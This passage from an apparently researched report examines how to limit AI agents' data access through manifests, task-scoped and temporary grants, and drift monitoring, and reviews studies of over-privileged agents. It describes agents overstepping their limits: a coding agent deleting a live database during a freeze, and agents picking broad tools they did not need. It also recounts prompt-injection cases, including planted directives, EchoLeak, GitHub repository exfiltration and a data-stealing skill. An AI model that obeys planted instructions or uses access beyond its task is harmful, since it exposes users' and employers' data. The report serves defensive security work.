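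The intersection is sometimes too strict. It would have stopped Hardy's compiler from writing to its statistics file, because the user had no right to that file either. It would also stop an assistant from telling an employee whether a holiday would leave the team short-staffed, if the answer depended on a rota the employee can't open. Hardy's solution was to attach authority to each use. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the output. Similarly, the firm could build a tool with its own permission to read the rota that returned only "yes" or "no", so the assistant would never see it.

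The intersection can also allow more access than the task needs. Baig and colleagues gave agents a task at one hotel on behalf of a user with rights to three. The agent's tool accepted the name of a hotel, and the server correctly checked that the user had rights to it. In 41 trials, the user's message asked for another hotel's figures, supposedly for a comparison. Agents requested them in 26 of those trials, and the server supplied them every time. Some readers may not count this as a leak, because the user had rights to both hotels, but text planted by an outsider could exploit the agent's ability to request another hotel's data.

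They then removed the hotel from the tool's inputs and had the server set it from the session. Across 56 trials, the tool never returned another hotel's data. In 12 of those trials, agents still got the data another way, because the test setup had left the record of their scope unprotected. A limit kept outside the model therefore works only if the agent can't alter it. Limiting access to one hotel also requires knowing which hotel the task concerns, which is easier for a booking tool than for a general assistant.

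### Drift after the check

An agent can pass its check and later end up with too much access without anyone deciding that it should. Microsoft (2026) lists ten common misconfigurations in Copilot Studio agents, several of which develop over time. Makers copy tools from one agent to another or leave them active after they are no longer needed. Owners leave the organisation while their agents keep running. Agents unused for weeks still have working connections to sensitive data.

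The right response depends on what has changed.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| An agent gets new access, directly or through a group | Recompute G and compare it with D at once |
| Somebody adds or updates a tool | Suspend the tool until the registry has checked its permissions against the manifest |
| Somebody edits the manifest | Run the whole deployment check again |
| Somebody adds many files, or a new kind of file, to a segment | Review the contents, since G and D will look unchanged |
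| The owner leaves | Appoint another owner or suspend the agent |
| The agent opens to a wider group of users | Test which rights apply to the new users |
| The developer changes the model | Repeat the tests of the agent's behaviour |

A tool needs a new check after an update, even if its name and inputs stay the same. Wei and Xiong (2026), in *Access Control for Agentic AI*, argue that permission to call a tool reveals little about what the call will do, and that enforcement should re-check a tool's effects whenever its version changes. For example, after an update, the benefits assistant's search tool might start sending questions to an outside service. Comparing hashes while the agent runs would detect such an update if the hash covered the tool's code.

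Changing the model doesn't change G, but it can change how often the agent misuses its access. Baig and colleagues gave agents a fake "system directive" to fetch another hotel's data. An older, smaller GPT model obeyed in all 18 trials in which the tool allowed it, while three newer GPT models refused in all 15 of theirs. The upgrade helped here, but a firm that switched to a cheaper model could see more misuse. If it had relied on the model's refusals to protect payroll, it would lose that protection even though no permissions had changed.

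To catch changes in access, the firm can keep comparing G with D after deployment, in four steps.

1. The directory and data stores report every change to a permission, a group or an agent's tools.
2. Software works out which agents the change affects and recomputes G for each, including access through groups.
3. It calculates G − D, the segments that an agent can open but doesn't declare.
4. If anything is left over, it suspends that access and alerts the owner.

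A nightly comparison of every agent would catch changes that the first step missed. If the firm relied on the nightly run alone, a mistaken grant would last 12 hours on average. An assistant that answered 200 questions a day, spread evenly over 24 hours, would answer about 100 of them with access it shouldn't have.

The software shouldn't resolve a mismatch by widening the manifest, just as it shouldn't after a refusal at deployment. An alert may be enough for a harmless segment, since suspending access can interrupt useful work. Payroll data is sensitive enough to justify suspending access before investigating the mismatch.

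Microsoft provides ready-made searches for the problems on its list, such as agents that use their maker's credentials or whose owners have disabled accounts. These searches look for risky settings but don't compare each agent's access with a list of what it should have. The search for unused actions could help an organisation reconsider N. If the benefits assistant hasn't opened a segment for 30 days, it may not need that segment, although one used only for the annual pension statement would look unused for most of the year.

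### How data leaves its segment

Filters protect data where the organisation stores it, but not the copies an agent keeps in its memory. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that memory can reveal sensitive data from earlier sessions. For example, an employee might mention a diagnosis to the benefits assistant while asking about leave. If the assistant has one memory for all its users, the diagnosis could appear in an answer to the employee's manager. A filter on the medical leave segment would not prevent this, because the assistant got the diagnosis directly from the employee.

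Zhang and colleagues propose a long-lived agent that keeps the user's profile and creates a temporary agent for each task. The temporary agent gets only the data the task needs and is deleted afterwards. The design relies partly on a language model to decide what the task needs, and the model can get this wrong. Keeping a separate memory for each user is a simpler precaution and would have kept the diagnosis from the manager.

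Caches cause a similar problem. To save time, a system may store an answer and reuse it when somebody asks the same question. If it matches on the question alone, an answer prepared for the personnel director can go to a contractor. The cache should also match on the user's permissions and discard answers when those permissions change. It will then reuse fewer answers and save less time.

Embeddings need the same protection as the text they represent, because somebody with a suitable model may be able to recover much of the wording from them. Even learning that a document exists can be harmful. If the search behaves differently when the medical leave segment contains a form about a particular colleague, an outsider might work out that the colleague is ill. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) covers methods that hide such signals, and notes that such protections commonly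 make retrieval slower or less useful.

Summaries can strip away a document's restrictions. Wei and Xiong give the example of an agent that passes a confidential document through a summarisation tool. The summary is a new file, and unless something carries the restriction over, anyone may be able to read it. A safe rule is to let people read a summary only if they may read every source. For a summary s of documents d₁ to dₙ:

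readers(s) = readers(d₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(dₙ)

The rule is often stricter than necessary. If one paragraph of a 20-page digest came from the board papers, only people with access to those papers could read any of the digest. The firm could instead have the agent produce two digests, or ask a person to approve sharing the full digest more widely.

Withdrawing the agent's access to a document doesn't delete these copies, and Wei and Xiong point out that it can't recall information already released. The firm can at least clean up its own systems if each memory, cached answer and summary carries a list of its sources. When somebody removes a payroll file that should never have been in the benefits site, software can find and delete everything derived from it.

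### Delegation to a second agent

An agent can also get data from another agent. Suppose an employee asks the benefits assistant about a colleague's salary, and the assistant passes the question to the payroll agent, which has legitimate access to payroll. If the payroll agent checks only that a trusted agent is calling, it will supply the salary even though the assistant's manifest doesn't include payroll data.

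Restrictions tend to get lost between systems. In Wei and Xiong's example, a policy allows an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The policy becomes a credential that allows the agent to send mail, and the mail service then checks only that the credential is valid, so no step enforces the original limit. Surapani and colleagues add that a second agent may have its own memory and credentials, which the first agent's limits don't cover.

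One remedy is to let delegation only narrow access. With G₁ for the benefits assistant and G₂ for the payroll agent, the request would reach

G₁ ∩ G₂ ∩ U

The two agents have only the handbook in common, so salaries are safe, but employees couldn't use this route to see their own payslips. To let them do so, the assistant could hand the employee over to the payroll agent, which would act with the employee's rights and reply directly. The payslip would then never enter the assistant's input or memory.

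### Harmless separately, revealing together

An agent can also disclose a protected fact without reading anything forbidden. Suppose the staff handbook lists who is covering for whom, and the benefits policies state that the firm arranges cover of more than 12 weeks only for medical leave. An employee who asks the assistant why a colleague has been away for four months may learn that the colleague is ill. The assistant has read only the two segments it is permitted to read, and the employee is allowed to open both. A person could make the same connection, but the assistant can search all 1,500 documents in seconds.

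Surapani and colleagues identify limiting such aggregation as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. Checks usually consider one request at a time, and in this case each request is legitimate. *Protection Is Not One Event* makes the related point that blocking all unauthorised retrieval doesn't control what a system discloses from authorised material.

Averages can reveal individual figures in a similar way. Suppose the payroll agent may tell managers average salaries but never individual ones. A manager learns that a team of ten earns £50,000 on average, and that without one colleague the other nine average £48,000. That colleague's salary must be 10 × £50,000 − 9 × £48,000, or £68,000. To prevent this, the agent's software would have to remember which averages each manager had already seen and refuse any new one whose group differed from an earlier group by only one person,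 though two managers could still combine averages they had obtained separately.

The firm could extend its ceiling to forbid certain combinations of segments, even when each segment is acceptable alone. Five segments make ten pairs, which a person could review in an afternoon. Fifty make 1,225, and reviewing pairs would miss facts that emerge only from three or more segments. It would make sense to start with the facts that need protection, such as who is ill, and check which documents contain clues to them. Forbidding the benefits assistant's two segments together would make it useless, whereas removing the names from the handbook's cover list would take a few minutes.

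## Can a scope fixed at deployment suit an agent whose tasks vary?

A manifest signed at deployment may govern an agent for months, and nobody can foresee every task the agent will be given in that time. A list long enough for every task gives the agent access to more data than most tasks need, while a shorter one makes some tasks impossible. This is the most serious objection to a fixed list, and careful drafting can't fully answer it, because both problems come from using one list for different tasks.

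Let N(t) be the segments that task t needs. If no task is to fail for lack of access, D must contain N(t) for every t, and the excess for each task is D minus N(t). Even with a correct two-segment manifest, the benefits assistant can search 1,500 documents when a question about the dress code requires only the staff handbook's 300, so 80% of its access is surplus for that question. The same manifest is too narrow when an employee asks whether the firm calculated their sick pay correctly, because the answer requires payroll and medical leave records.

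The task doesn't fully determine N(t) either, because the same task can have several solutions. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that has to write a report from approved records. It could process them on the spot, or it could retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it requests, even though the first plan would do the job with less. Zhou and Zhang therefore want the agent to look first for an adequate plan π whose required permissions, A(π), fall within its existing grant:

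A(π) ⊆ G

Only if the search fails should the agent request more access, offer a reduced result or ask the user to clarify the task.

Sometimes a task has no single smallest grant. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) gives the example of a Microsoft Graph task for which either of two permissions is enough, and neither includes everything the other allows. Microsoft rates both at the same privilege level, so the rating doesn't help choose between them.

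### Treating each run as a separate agent

The 2026 Singapore Consensus advises attaching permissions to each task rather than to a long-lived agent. An agent that needs more access must then get explicit authorisation for it, instead of inheriting it from a broad grant made at deployment.

Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, takes this further. The design comes from Cloudflare, a network and security company, and defines an agent as one run of one task. If the same software starts a different task, or repeats the job the next night, that counts as a new agent with a new credential. Access is set as follows:

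1. Somebody writes a template for each kind of task, such as "may read these three tables and post to this channel".
2. When a run starts, software intersects the template with the access of whoever started it and of the agent service, and then applies the data owners' rules.
3. The run receives a credential that expires no later than the task ends.
4. During the run, access can shrink but never grow. Work that needs more access has to start as a newly authorised task.

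Silverlock's worked example is a nightly job that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers and posts a summary for the finance team. The job starts with access to the processor's support channel, in case of problems. When the report arrives, the system closes that channel before showing the report to the model. If the agent then follows an instruction planted in a ledger to attach the account history to a support case, the attempt fails because the channel is closed. Silverlock reports no measurements.

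The design still allows a lasting identity. Each credential records which agent is acting, for whom and on what task, and one agent service can run many tasks. A firm could register the service once and bind a set of templates to it, each serving as a small manifest.

Templates work best for scheduled jobs, because each job is identified before it starts. The benefits assistant receives questions in ordinary language, so something has to match each question to a template.

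### Working out what a task needs

Enforcing a task's scope is fairly easy once somebody has written it correctly. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) tested five small language models in 128 prompt-injection scenarios, submitting each request a model made to the same service under several kinds of credential. With a broad credential, between 8.9% and 37.8% of decisions led to a harmful action, depending on the model. With credentials limited to the task, none did, and the service allowed every request that the task permitted. However, the researcher supplied the scopes, so the experiment doesn't show whether software could have worked them out.

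Software can try to infer the scope from the wording of a request. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, created test data for this, based on an invented company with six departments. A language model wrote 600 work requests without seeing the list of 15 permissions, which included reading the database, reading email and sending email outside the company. In a separate step, a model labelled each request with the fewest permissions it required.

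The data also illustrated how a fixed list can be too narrow. The company's policy limited the scope of each department's agents, and 46 of the 600 requests (7.7%) initially needed something outside that limit. Noyan reduced the number to three by revising the policy and the data together. A real firm can also revise its policy, but it has less control over what its staff ask for.

In a second paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) trained a small language model on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. The model reads a request and estimates how likely the task is to need each permission. The system then grants the permissions that score above a threshold, which is higher for riskier permissions.

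Noyan measured exposure by giving each permission a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to its risk, and the weights add up to 31. The table shows how much of that total each method removed on average, and how many tasks lost a permission they needed.

| Method | Exposure removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Grant all 15 permissions | 0% | 0% |
| Department ceiling alone | 27.9% | 2% |
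| Classifier alone | 84.2% | 21% |
| Ceiling and classifier together | 84.4% | 23% |

Scoping by task removed about three times as much exposure as scoping by department, but it would have left 23% of tasks unable to finish without further access. Noyan had set a limit of under 10% before the experiments. Even at its most permissive setting, the classifier would have left 16% of tasks unable to finish. The test set was small, but the 95% confidence interval for the 23% figure, about 16% to 32%, is still well above the limit.

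The 84.4% figure also overstates how well the system works, because it counts every permission removed, including those the task needed. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. The ceiling's extra 0.2 percentage points came entirely from two tasks that lost a permission they needed.

Given six examples as a guide, Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger commercial model, withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks and granted at least one unneeded permission in 42%. The trained classifier, at the same thresholds, withheld a needed permission in 21% and granted an unneeded one in 23%. An organisation has to choose which error it prefers, depending on how sensitive the data is.

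At the settings used in the table, the classifier's most common unnecessary grant was permission to read the database, which made up a quarter of such grants and 34% of the risk-weighted excess. Noyan attributes this mainly to the permission itself, which covers both harmless and sensitive data, so even a perfect classifier couldn't grant access to one without the other. Splitting the permission by sensitivity should help. Knowledge scopes already make a similar distinction, and it is easier to judge whether a task needs payroll data than whether it needs "the database".

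Noyan also tried banning risky pairs of permissions, such as reading the database and making web requests. When the bans applied to the department ceilings, they blocked 57 legitimate tasks, 56 of which didn't need both permissions. A ban on combinations may therefore work better if software applies it to the permissions each task uses, though Noyan didn't test this. When the bans applied after the classifier had narrowed the grant, they removed nothing, because no banned pairs remained.

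An agent can also set the scope when it delegates work. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trained a model to do this and compared it with the untrained version. In one case, an agent had to judge a reported boundary change from satellite images and legal documents, with help from several subagents. The untrained model gave the image-analysis subagent the entire image folder and three tools for searching and reading it. The trained model gave it two images, one file of data about them and a single reading tool, and the agent still completed the task. This was one selected case, so it is weak evidence of how often the narrower grants would be enough.

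All the requests in Noyan's test were honest. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated prompt may contain a request for a broader scope than the user intended, and a classifier that reads the prompt could be fooled. The department ceiling in Noyan's design limits the damage, because a fooled classifier cannot grant anything outside it. This is a good reason to keep a fixed limit even when software sets a narrower scope for each task.

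### Elastic least privilege

A task's needs are hard to predict from the first message, partly because the agent discovers some of them along the way. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes that an agent start with a small baseline of access and borrow more as it works. The agent's owner sets an outer limit, called the envelope, on what the agent can borrow. Each loan expires automatically, and while it lasts it uses up a budget that refills over time.

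The cost per minute is

ρ = s × Σ h·w

where the sum covers everything the agent has borrowed. The weight w reflects how powerful the access is, and the paper suggests 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for changing settings or permissions. The factor h starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps making requests. The factor s depends on how close the session is to combining untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. With one of these present, s is 1.5, and with two it is 3. The system refuses the third whatever the budget. Returning the access doesn't reset s, because the model may still have the data in its input.

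In the paper's example, a coding assistant repairs a program that no longer builds. It borrows permission to read the code for six minutes while it finds the fault, then adds permission to write for another six, and returns both. This uses 93 units, whereas borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240. The figures come from a simulation with parameters chosen to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how a real agent would behave.

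The scheme requires more of the planner, the part of the agent (usually the language model) that chooses its next step. Before the planner chooses, the scheme shows it how much access each option would need and how much access it holds but isn't using. The planner is supposed to prefer the option that needs less access, return access it has finished with, and look for a route that needs less access when the system refuses a request. It is an open question whether models would do this reliably, especially as agents often choose a more powerful tool than they need. The limits don't depend on the planner doing this, because separate software issues and withdraws the credentials.

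Time limits protect data less well when an agent only reads. At the suggested rates, the benefits assistant might use 1.5 units of its budget per minute of access to the medical leave segment, or 6 units for four minutes and 90 for an hour. But it could search all 2,500 documents within seconds, so four minutes of access is not much safer than an hour. The paper acknowledges that its budget limits exposure but not harm, and recommends a ban, or approval for each use, where misuse can't be undone. For the benefits assistant, limiting access to one employee's records would protect the data better than shortening the access.

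### The manifest as an outer limit

All these designs keep some limit that the agent can't widen during a task. Noyan uses the department ceiling, Silverlock the task template and elastic least privilege the envelope. A manifest can play the same role, with a narrower grant inside it for each task:

G(t) ⊆ D ⊆ C

G(t) is the data the agent's credentials let it read during task t. A good grant also contains everything the task needs, so N(t) ⊆ G(t), but as before, the registry can't check this condition.

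Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (July 2026) recommends a similar arrangement. The agent keeps one stable identity with a minimal standing role. When a workflow needs more, the agent receives narrow, temporary access, then returns to the minimal role when the workflow ends. Microsoft warns that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, notes that many organisations don't yet limit access to when it is needed, even for human users.

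Temporary grants fit well with the binding described earlier because they leave the manifest unchanged. Its signature and hash remain valid, and the agent doesn't need a new deployment check for each task. Software that keeps comparing G with D will flag only the temporary grants that fall outside the manifest.

The manifest also needs to show whether access to each segment is standing or available on request. Before deployment, the registry would check that the agent's standing credentials open only the standing segments, and that the service issuing temporary credentials refuses anything the manifest omits. Otherwise, an agent could pass the check and later get temporary access to segments outside its manifest.

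A person or software also has to approve each temporary grant. Asking a person every time soon stops working, because people who see many harmless requests begin to approve them without reading. NIST compares this to attacks that send login prompts repeatedly until the victim accepts one. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* cites Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure doesn't show how many of the prompts deserved approval, but it suggests that one more prompt would seldom stop anything. Silverlock reserves human approval for new or changed templates and a few high-risk actions. Software handles the rest, allowing only what the template covers.

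An organisation can also make a fixed list fit better by giving each agent less varied work. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests dividing agents by function, such as separating an IT helpdesk from HR self-service. The benefits assistant is already specialised like this. Dividing agents creates more manifests to maintain, but each one is shorter and easier to review.

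### A routine question and an unusual one

Suppose an employee asks the benefits assistant how many weeks of parental leave the firm offers. The answer is in the benefits policies, so a grant for this task alone would cover 1,200 documents instead of 1,500. The other 300 are the staff handbook, which every employee can already read, so scoping each task separately gains almost nothing here. And if software misjudged 23% of questions, as in Noyan's test, the assistant would lack a document it needed for 46 of 200 questions a day. The rate would probably be lower with only two segments to choose between, but the fixed list is still the better choice because the extra access does no harm.

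Suppose another employee returns from four months of medical leave and asks whether the firm paid them the right amount of sick pay. The assistant needs the sick pay rules, the dates of absence and the payslips, but its manifest covers only the rules. Adding payroll and medical leave as standing segments would let the assistant answer, but it could then also read 42,500 more documents on every other task.

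Following Zhou and Zhang, the assistant should first try to help with its existing access. It could explain the rules and do the calculation with dates and amounts that the employee types in. That may be all the employee wants, and nobody has to grant the assistant more access.

If the employee wants the assistant to check the firm's own records, a temporary grant could give it access to one medical leave form and four monthly payslips for ten minutes, which is five documents instead of 42,500. The data stores would have to support grants for individual records, because temporary access to all of payroll would expose everyone's salary. The manifest would also have to list payroll and medical leave as available on request, and the ceiling would have to allow this. If the firm's policy bars assistants that answer staff questions from reading payroll, the registry would reject this manifest,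 and the assistant should refer the employee to the payroll agent.

Temporary grants solve the problem of a fixed list that is too wide, provided that something can judge what each task needs. They help with a list that is too narrow only if somebody foresaw the need and included the segment. Otherwise, the assistant has to refuse until its owner gets a new manifest approved. That is reasonable for a benefits assistant, since the firm would want a person to consider an unanticipated request for payroll data.

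Refusals can also show the owner where the manifest is too narrow. In Silverlock's design, software proposes a wider template when the same refusal keeps occurring in failed tasks, and a person decides whether to accept it. Any change applies only to future tasks. Silverlock cautions that repeated refusals prove little by themselves, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

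The objection is harder to answer for a general-purpose agent. The coding assistant in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* works for a user with access to 50 code repositories. Any of them might need a repair, so the envelope allows reading and writing in all 50, while the baseline covers only the public discussion of problems in two. A manifest that listed the entire envelope would be accurate, and a registry could check it, but it would do little to restrict any particular repair. Protection would depend mostly on how well the system chose the temporary grants, which it does after the deployment check.

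## How common are over-provisioned agents, and what harm have they done?

No reliable figure exists for how many agents can read more than their work requires. To produce one, researchers would need the access rights of many agents in use and a judgement of what each agent's job involves, and organisations seldom publish either. Most research instead examines what anyone can download or simulate, such as MCP servers, add-on skills and models' choices in tests. Only some of it measures excess access in the sense of G minus N.

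### MCP servers

Bühler and colleagues cite two 2025 studies as evidence of "widespread over-privileged servers". Both studies are useful, but neither counted over-privileged servers.

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,899 open-source servers and looked for security flaws using SonarQube, a general-purpose code scanner. They found flaws in 42 servers, which they reported as 7.2%, so the percentage seems to refer to about 583 servers, not all 1,899. The most common flaw was a password or key left in the code (3.6%). About 1.4%, or eight servers, lacked access control. That flaw lets unauthorized callers use a server, which is different from over-provisioning, where the server itself can open data its job doesn't require.

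Hasan and colleagues, most of them at Queen's University in Canada, found excess access when they installed some of the servers by hand. One server that works with Apple's Notes app required access to the whole disk to read a single database of notes. A scanner built for MCP servers missed this because it examines the descriptions of tools, not their code. The researchers give such cases as examples and don't count them.

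*We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) scanned the code of 2,562 MCP servers for calls to sensitive functions. It found network functions in 1,438 servers (56%), system functions, such as those that start other programs, in 1,237 (48%), and file functions in 613 (24%). But a server that fetches web pages has to use the network, so a network function doesn't show that a server has too much access. The figures are better evidence of how much damage a faulty or malicious server could do, since these servers often run with all their user's privileges.

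Wei and Xiong report a larger measurement from 2026, which covered 7,973 live servers that agents reach over the internet. Of these, 40.55% offered tools without any authentication. This is a serious weakness, but it is again a missing check on callers, and the measurement does not show whether the agents that use those servers have more access than they need.

### Skills that exceed the task

*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring excess. It studies skills, which are packages of written instructions and optional scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. The paper's software, also called SkillScope, tests a skill in four steps.

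1. It maps the actions that the skill's instructions and code can lead to, and flags any that don't fit the skill's stated purpose.
2. It writes realistic user requests that could trigger the flagged actions.
3. It runs the skill on each request, both with and without the flagged action.
4. It counts the action as excessive if the request didn't authorise it, or if the task succeeded without it.

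The last step tests N in practice for one task, with a language model as the judge. The researchers, from Chinese universities, applied it to 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and found excessive actions in 6,590 of them (9.6%). Of those, 2,961 (4.3% of the total) collected data or sent it out unnecessarily, and the rest ran commands or performed other operations that the task didn't need.

The 9.6% figure may be too high. In a trial on 200 skills that people had labelled, SkillScope wrongly flagged 6 of the 100 acceptable ones. If it made the same error across the whole collection, about 60% of its findings would be false alarms, and the true share of excessive skills would be nearer 4%. But the researchers also reviewed 300 of the flagged skills by hand and judged about 94% of the findings correct. The trial's error rate may have been higher because its acceptable skills were unusually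 hard to judge. Until somebody explains the difference, a range of 4% to 10% is safer than a single figure.

A skill's author can also declare which tools the skill uses. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared these declarations with the skills' contents, using 6,309 listings from two marketplaces, chosen mostly from the middle of the popularity range. Of the 6,061 listings with a readable header, only 770 (12.7%) declared any tools, and 59% of those understated what the skill's files could do. The share that understated was 88% on one marketplace and 31% on the other.

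Four of the paper's five authors work for companies, and a language model inferred what each skill could do, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. "Understated" may also sound worse than it is, because the header is meant to list only the tools that the agent may run without asking the user for confirmation, and a skill can still use others. Even so, a registry that used these headers as manifests would badly understate what many skills can do.

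### The opposite error in Android apps

Android developers often requested more permissions than their apps needed. *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015) recounts the best-known measurement, in which Felt and colleagues worked out which permission each Android function required, then compared the permissions an app requested with the functions its code used. About a third of the apps requested unnecessary permissions. More than half of those apps requested only one, and 94% requested four or fewer.

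Pandey and colleagues attribute the difference to enforcement. Android blocks any permission that an app hasn't requested, so a developer soon notices a missing permission because the app doesn't work, but may never notice an unnecessary one. A skill can use tools that its header doesn't list, so its author has little reason to list them all. If agent platforms begin to enforce manifests, more skills will probably request access they don't need, as happens on Android.

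The comparison is limited because an agent has no fixed code from which to estimate its needs. The number of unneeded permissions is also a poor measure of the damage they could do, because a single one might give access to payroll.

### Do agents use access they don't need?

Excess access would matter less if agents didn't use it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do in 544 simulated scenarios. In each one, the agent had a task and six tools, three narrow and three with broader powers, any one of which could complete the task. In one scenario, the agent had to change the name of an employee's manager. The narrow tools made the change through the personnel system, with its usual checks, while one of the broad tools wrote directly to the database.

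The first call to each narrow tool failed with a temporary error, such as a service being down for maintenance. The researchers, from Chinese universities and institutes, counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a broad tool before trying all the narrow ones. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. The scenarios closest to this report's subject are those where a broad tool exposed more data than necessary. In these, the rates ranged from 1.0% to 54.5%.

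Failures made the models more likely to choose broad tools. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 scenarios. It switched to a broad tool after trying one narrow tool in 13 scenarios, and after trying two in 35.

Yang and colleagues gave every agent more access than it needed, so their benchmark shows what agents do with excess access, not how common over-provisioned agents are. The rates may overstate the problem for a reliable system, where narrow tools would fail less often. But the benchmark doesn't count an agent as over-privileged if it tried each narrow tool once and then turned to a broad one, even though a second attempt with a narrow tool would have worked.

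Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, point out this gap. In October they reran all 544 scenarios on eight models, labelling each tool with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. The labels cut the rate of over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, and the model with that largest drop had its rate halved. Labels in the same format that gave a tool's response time had no such effect, so the improvement came from the information about privilege rather than the extra text.

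On most models, however, the labels mainly delayed the switch to a broad tool. Adding an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool worked better. The share of scenarios that agents completed without any broad tool rose on seven of the eight models, and the largest gain was from 18.8% to 51.1%. The runs on the five larger models cost only about $118, and a firm could take such labels from its manifests. But even after the largest gain, the agent failed to complete nearly half of the scenarios with narrow tools alone.

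The result also depends heavily on how researchers define excess. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from several American universities and Adobe Research, tested ten models on 1,543 requests involving email, online shopping and files. Each model received a skill and a list of more than 50 tools, and chose all the tools it would use. Between 43.8% and 61.2% of the choices were over-privileged. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 56.0%, compared with below 10% in Yang and colleagues' test.

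Part of the gap comes from a stricter rule. FORTIS counts any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as over-privileged, even if that tool is no more powerful than the others. It also makes the broad tools easier to use by requiring fewer details from the model. Such tools exist in practice, and it is useful to know that models tend to choose them, but the 56.0% is not the chance that an agent will open forbidden data. In a separate test with 600 requests, the models chose among skills ranked by privilege, so an over-privileged choice was a more powerful one. They failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of those requests, mostly because they chose a more powerful skill than the request needed.

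Newer models have since joined or replaced the ones in these tests. Parkinson and colleagues used a later model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, to write their labels. Newer models may well choose more carefully, but a firm that withdraws its benefits assistant's access to payroll doesn't need to know how often the model would have used it.

### Figures from organisations

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* argues that organisations rarely achieve least privilege even for older kinds of program. It cites two measurements of excess access in working systems, neither of them about agents. In a vendor's analysis of several cloud services, users and programs exercised only 1% of the permissions they held. A separate study found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are scripts that run automatically when something happens to a software project, had more privilege than they needed.

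The 1% figure needs care, because some unused permissions are still necessary. An administrator may need permission to restore a backup but not use it for years. Cloud permissions also cover operations such as creating or deleting a machine, so the figure isn't a share of documents. It does suggest that a firm that copies its existing roles to its agents will give them a lot of access that nobody was using.

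Surveys of managers about their agents are weaker evidence. A manager can report that an agent read something it shouldn't have only if somebody noticed. The answers also tend to mix agents that had too much access with agents that misused access they needed. Companies that sell identity software pay for many of these surveys and benefit if the problem looks large. It would be more informative to ask managers for figures they can look up, such as how many agents they compared with a written list of permitted data last year, and how many of those had access beyond it.

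### Four cases

The best-documented case of excess data access involves GitHub. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* reports that an agent read an instruction somebody had placed in a public code repository, then opened its user's private repositories and published their contents. In the paper's example, an agent whose user signs in with an older type of token gets about 40 tools that work in every repository the user can open, and 16 of those tools can make changes. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two tools, both read-only.

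Bühler and colleagues list EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, among incidents that show the need for firmer limits on agents. Researchers disclosed in 2025 that an email from an outsider could cause the assistant to pass on data from its user's files and messages. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been affected, so EchoLeak is evidence of possible harm rather than a known loss.

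A coding agent on Replit, a programming platform, deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the running software. Bühler and colleagues explain that the agent had access to the database and mishandled empty inputs. No data leaked, but the cause was similar, since the agent had more access than its work at the time required.

The 2026 case is a skill called "deep-work", which Wu and colleagues found in a public marketplace. It records a user's working sessions and charts them. When the user asks for the chart, the skill also instructs the agent to collect details of the computer, its network settings and the command history, and to send them to an outside recipient. The number of people who lost data this way is unknown.

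| Case | What the agent could reach | What the work required | Would a deployment-time check have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub token | Every repository the user could open | Read access to one repository | Yes, if the manifest listed one repository |
| EchoLeak | Everything the user could open in Microsoft 365 | The few items relevant to a question | Probably not |
| Replit | A live database, including the power to delete it | No changes during the freeze | Only if the manifest left out the live database |
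| "deep-work" skill | The computer's settings and command history | A local record of working sessions | Yes, if the manifest listed only that record |

The check works best in the GitHub case, because the token gives access to far more than the task needs and software can read the token's limits. Even there, the agent would pass if its owner had listed every repository in the manifest in case a later task needed one.

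EchoLeak would have passed the check for a different reason. Copilot's purpose is to search whatever its user can open, so its access matched its declared scope. A narrower agent would have had less data to leak, but a general assistant needs a different safeguard, such as controls on what it can send out after reading an outsider's email.

The Replit agent's access may have been appropriate before the freeze, a temporary ban on changes. A manifest signed earlier wouldn't reflect the ban, so someone would have had to suspend the agent's credentials when the freeze started. Letting the agent work on a copy of the database would have been safer both before and during the freeze, and a registry could enforce that by refusing any manifest that lists the live database.

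The "deep-work" skill shows why a registry should check the agent's account as well as its add-ons. Pandey and colleagues explain that installing a skill gives the agent no new privileges, because the skill uses the ones the agent already has. If an employee's agent runs under the employee's own login, it can read the command history before anyone installs the skill. Checking that login against a one-line manifest at that point would reveal the excess access, whatever skills the employee added later. The manifest would also have to cover outgoing messages, because a list of knowledge scopes doesn't limit where the data goes.

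### How the excess arises

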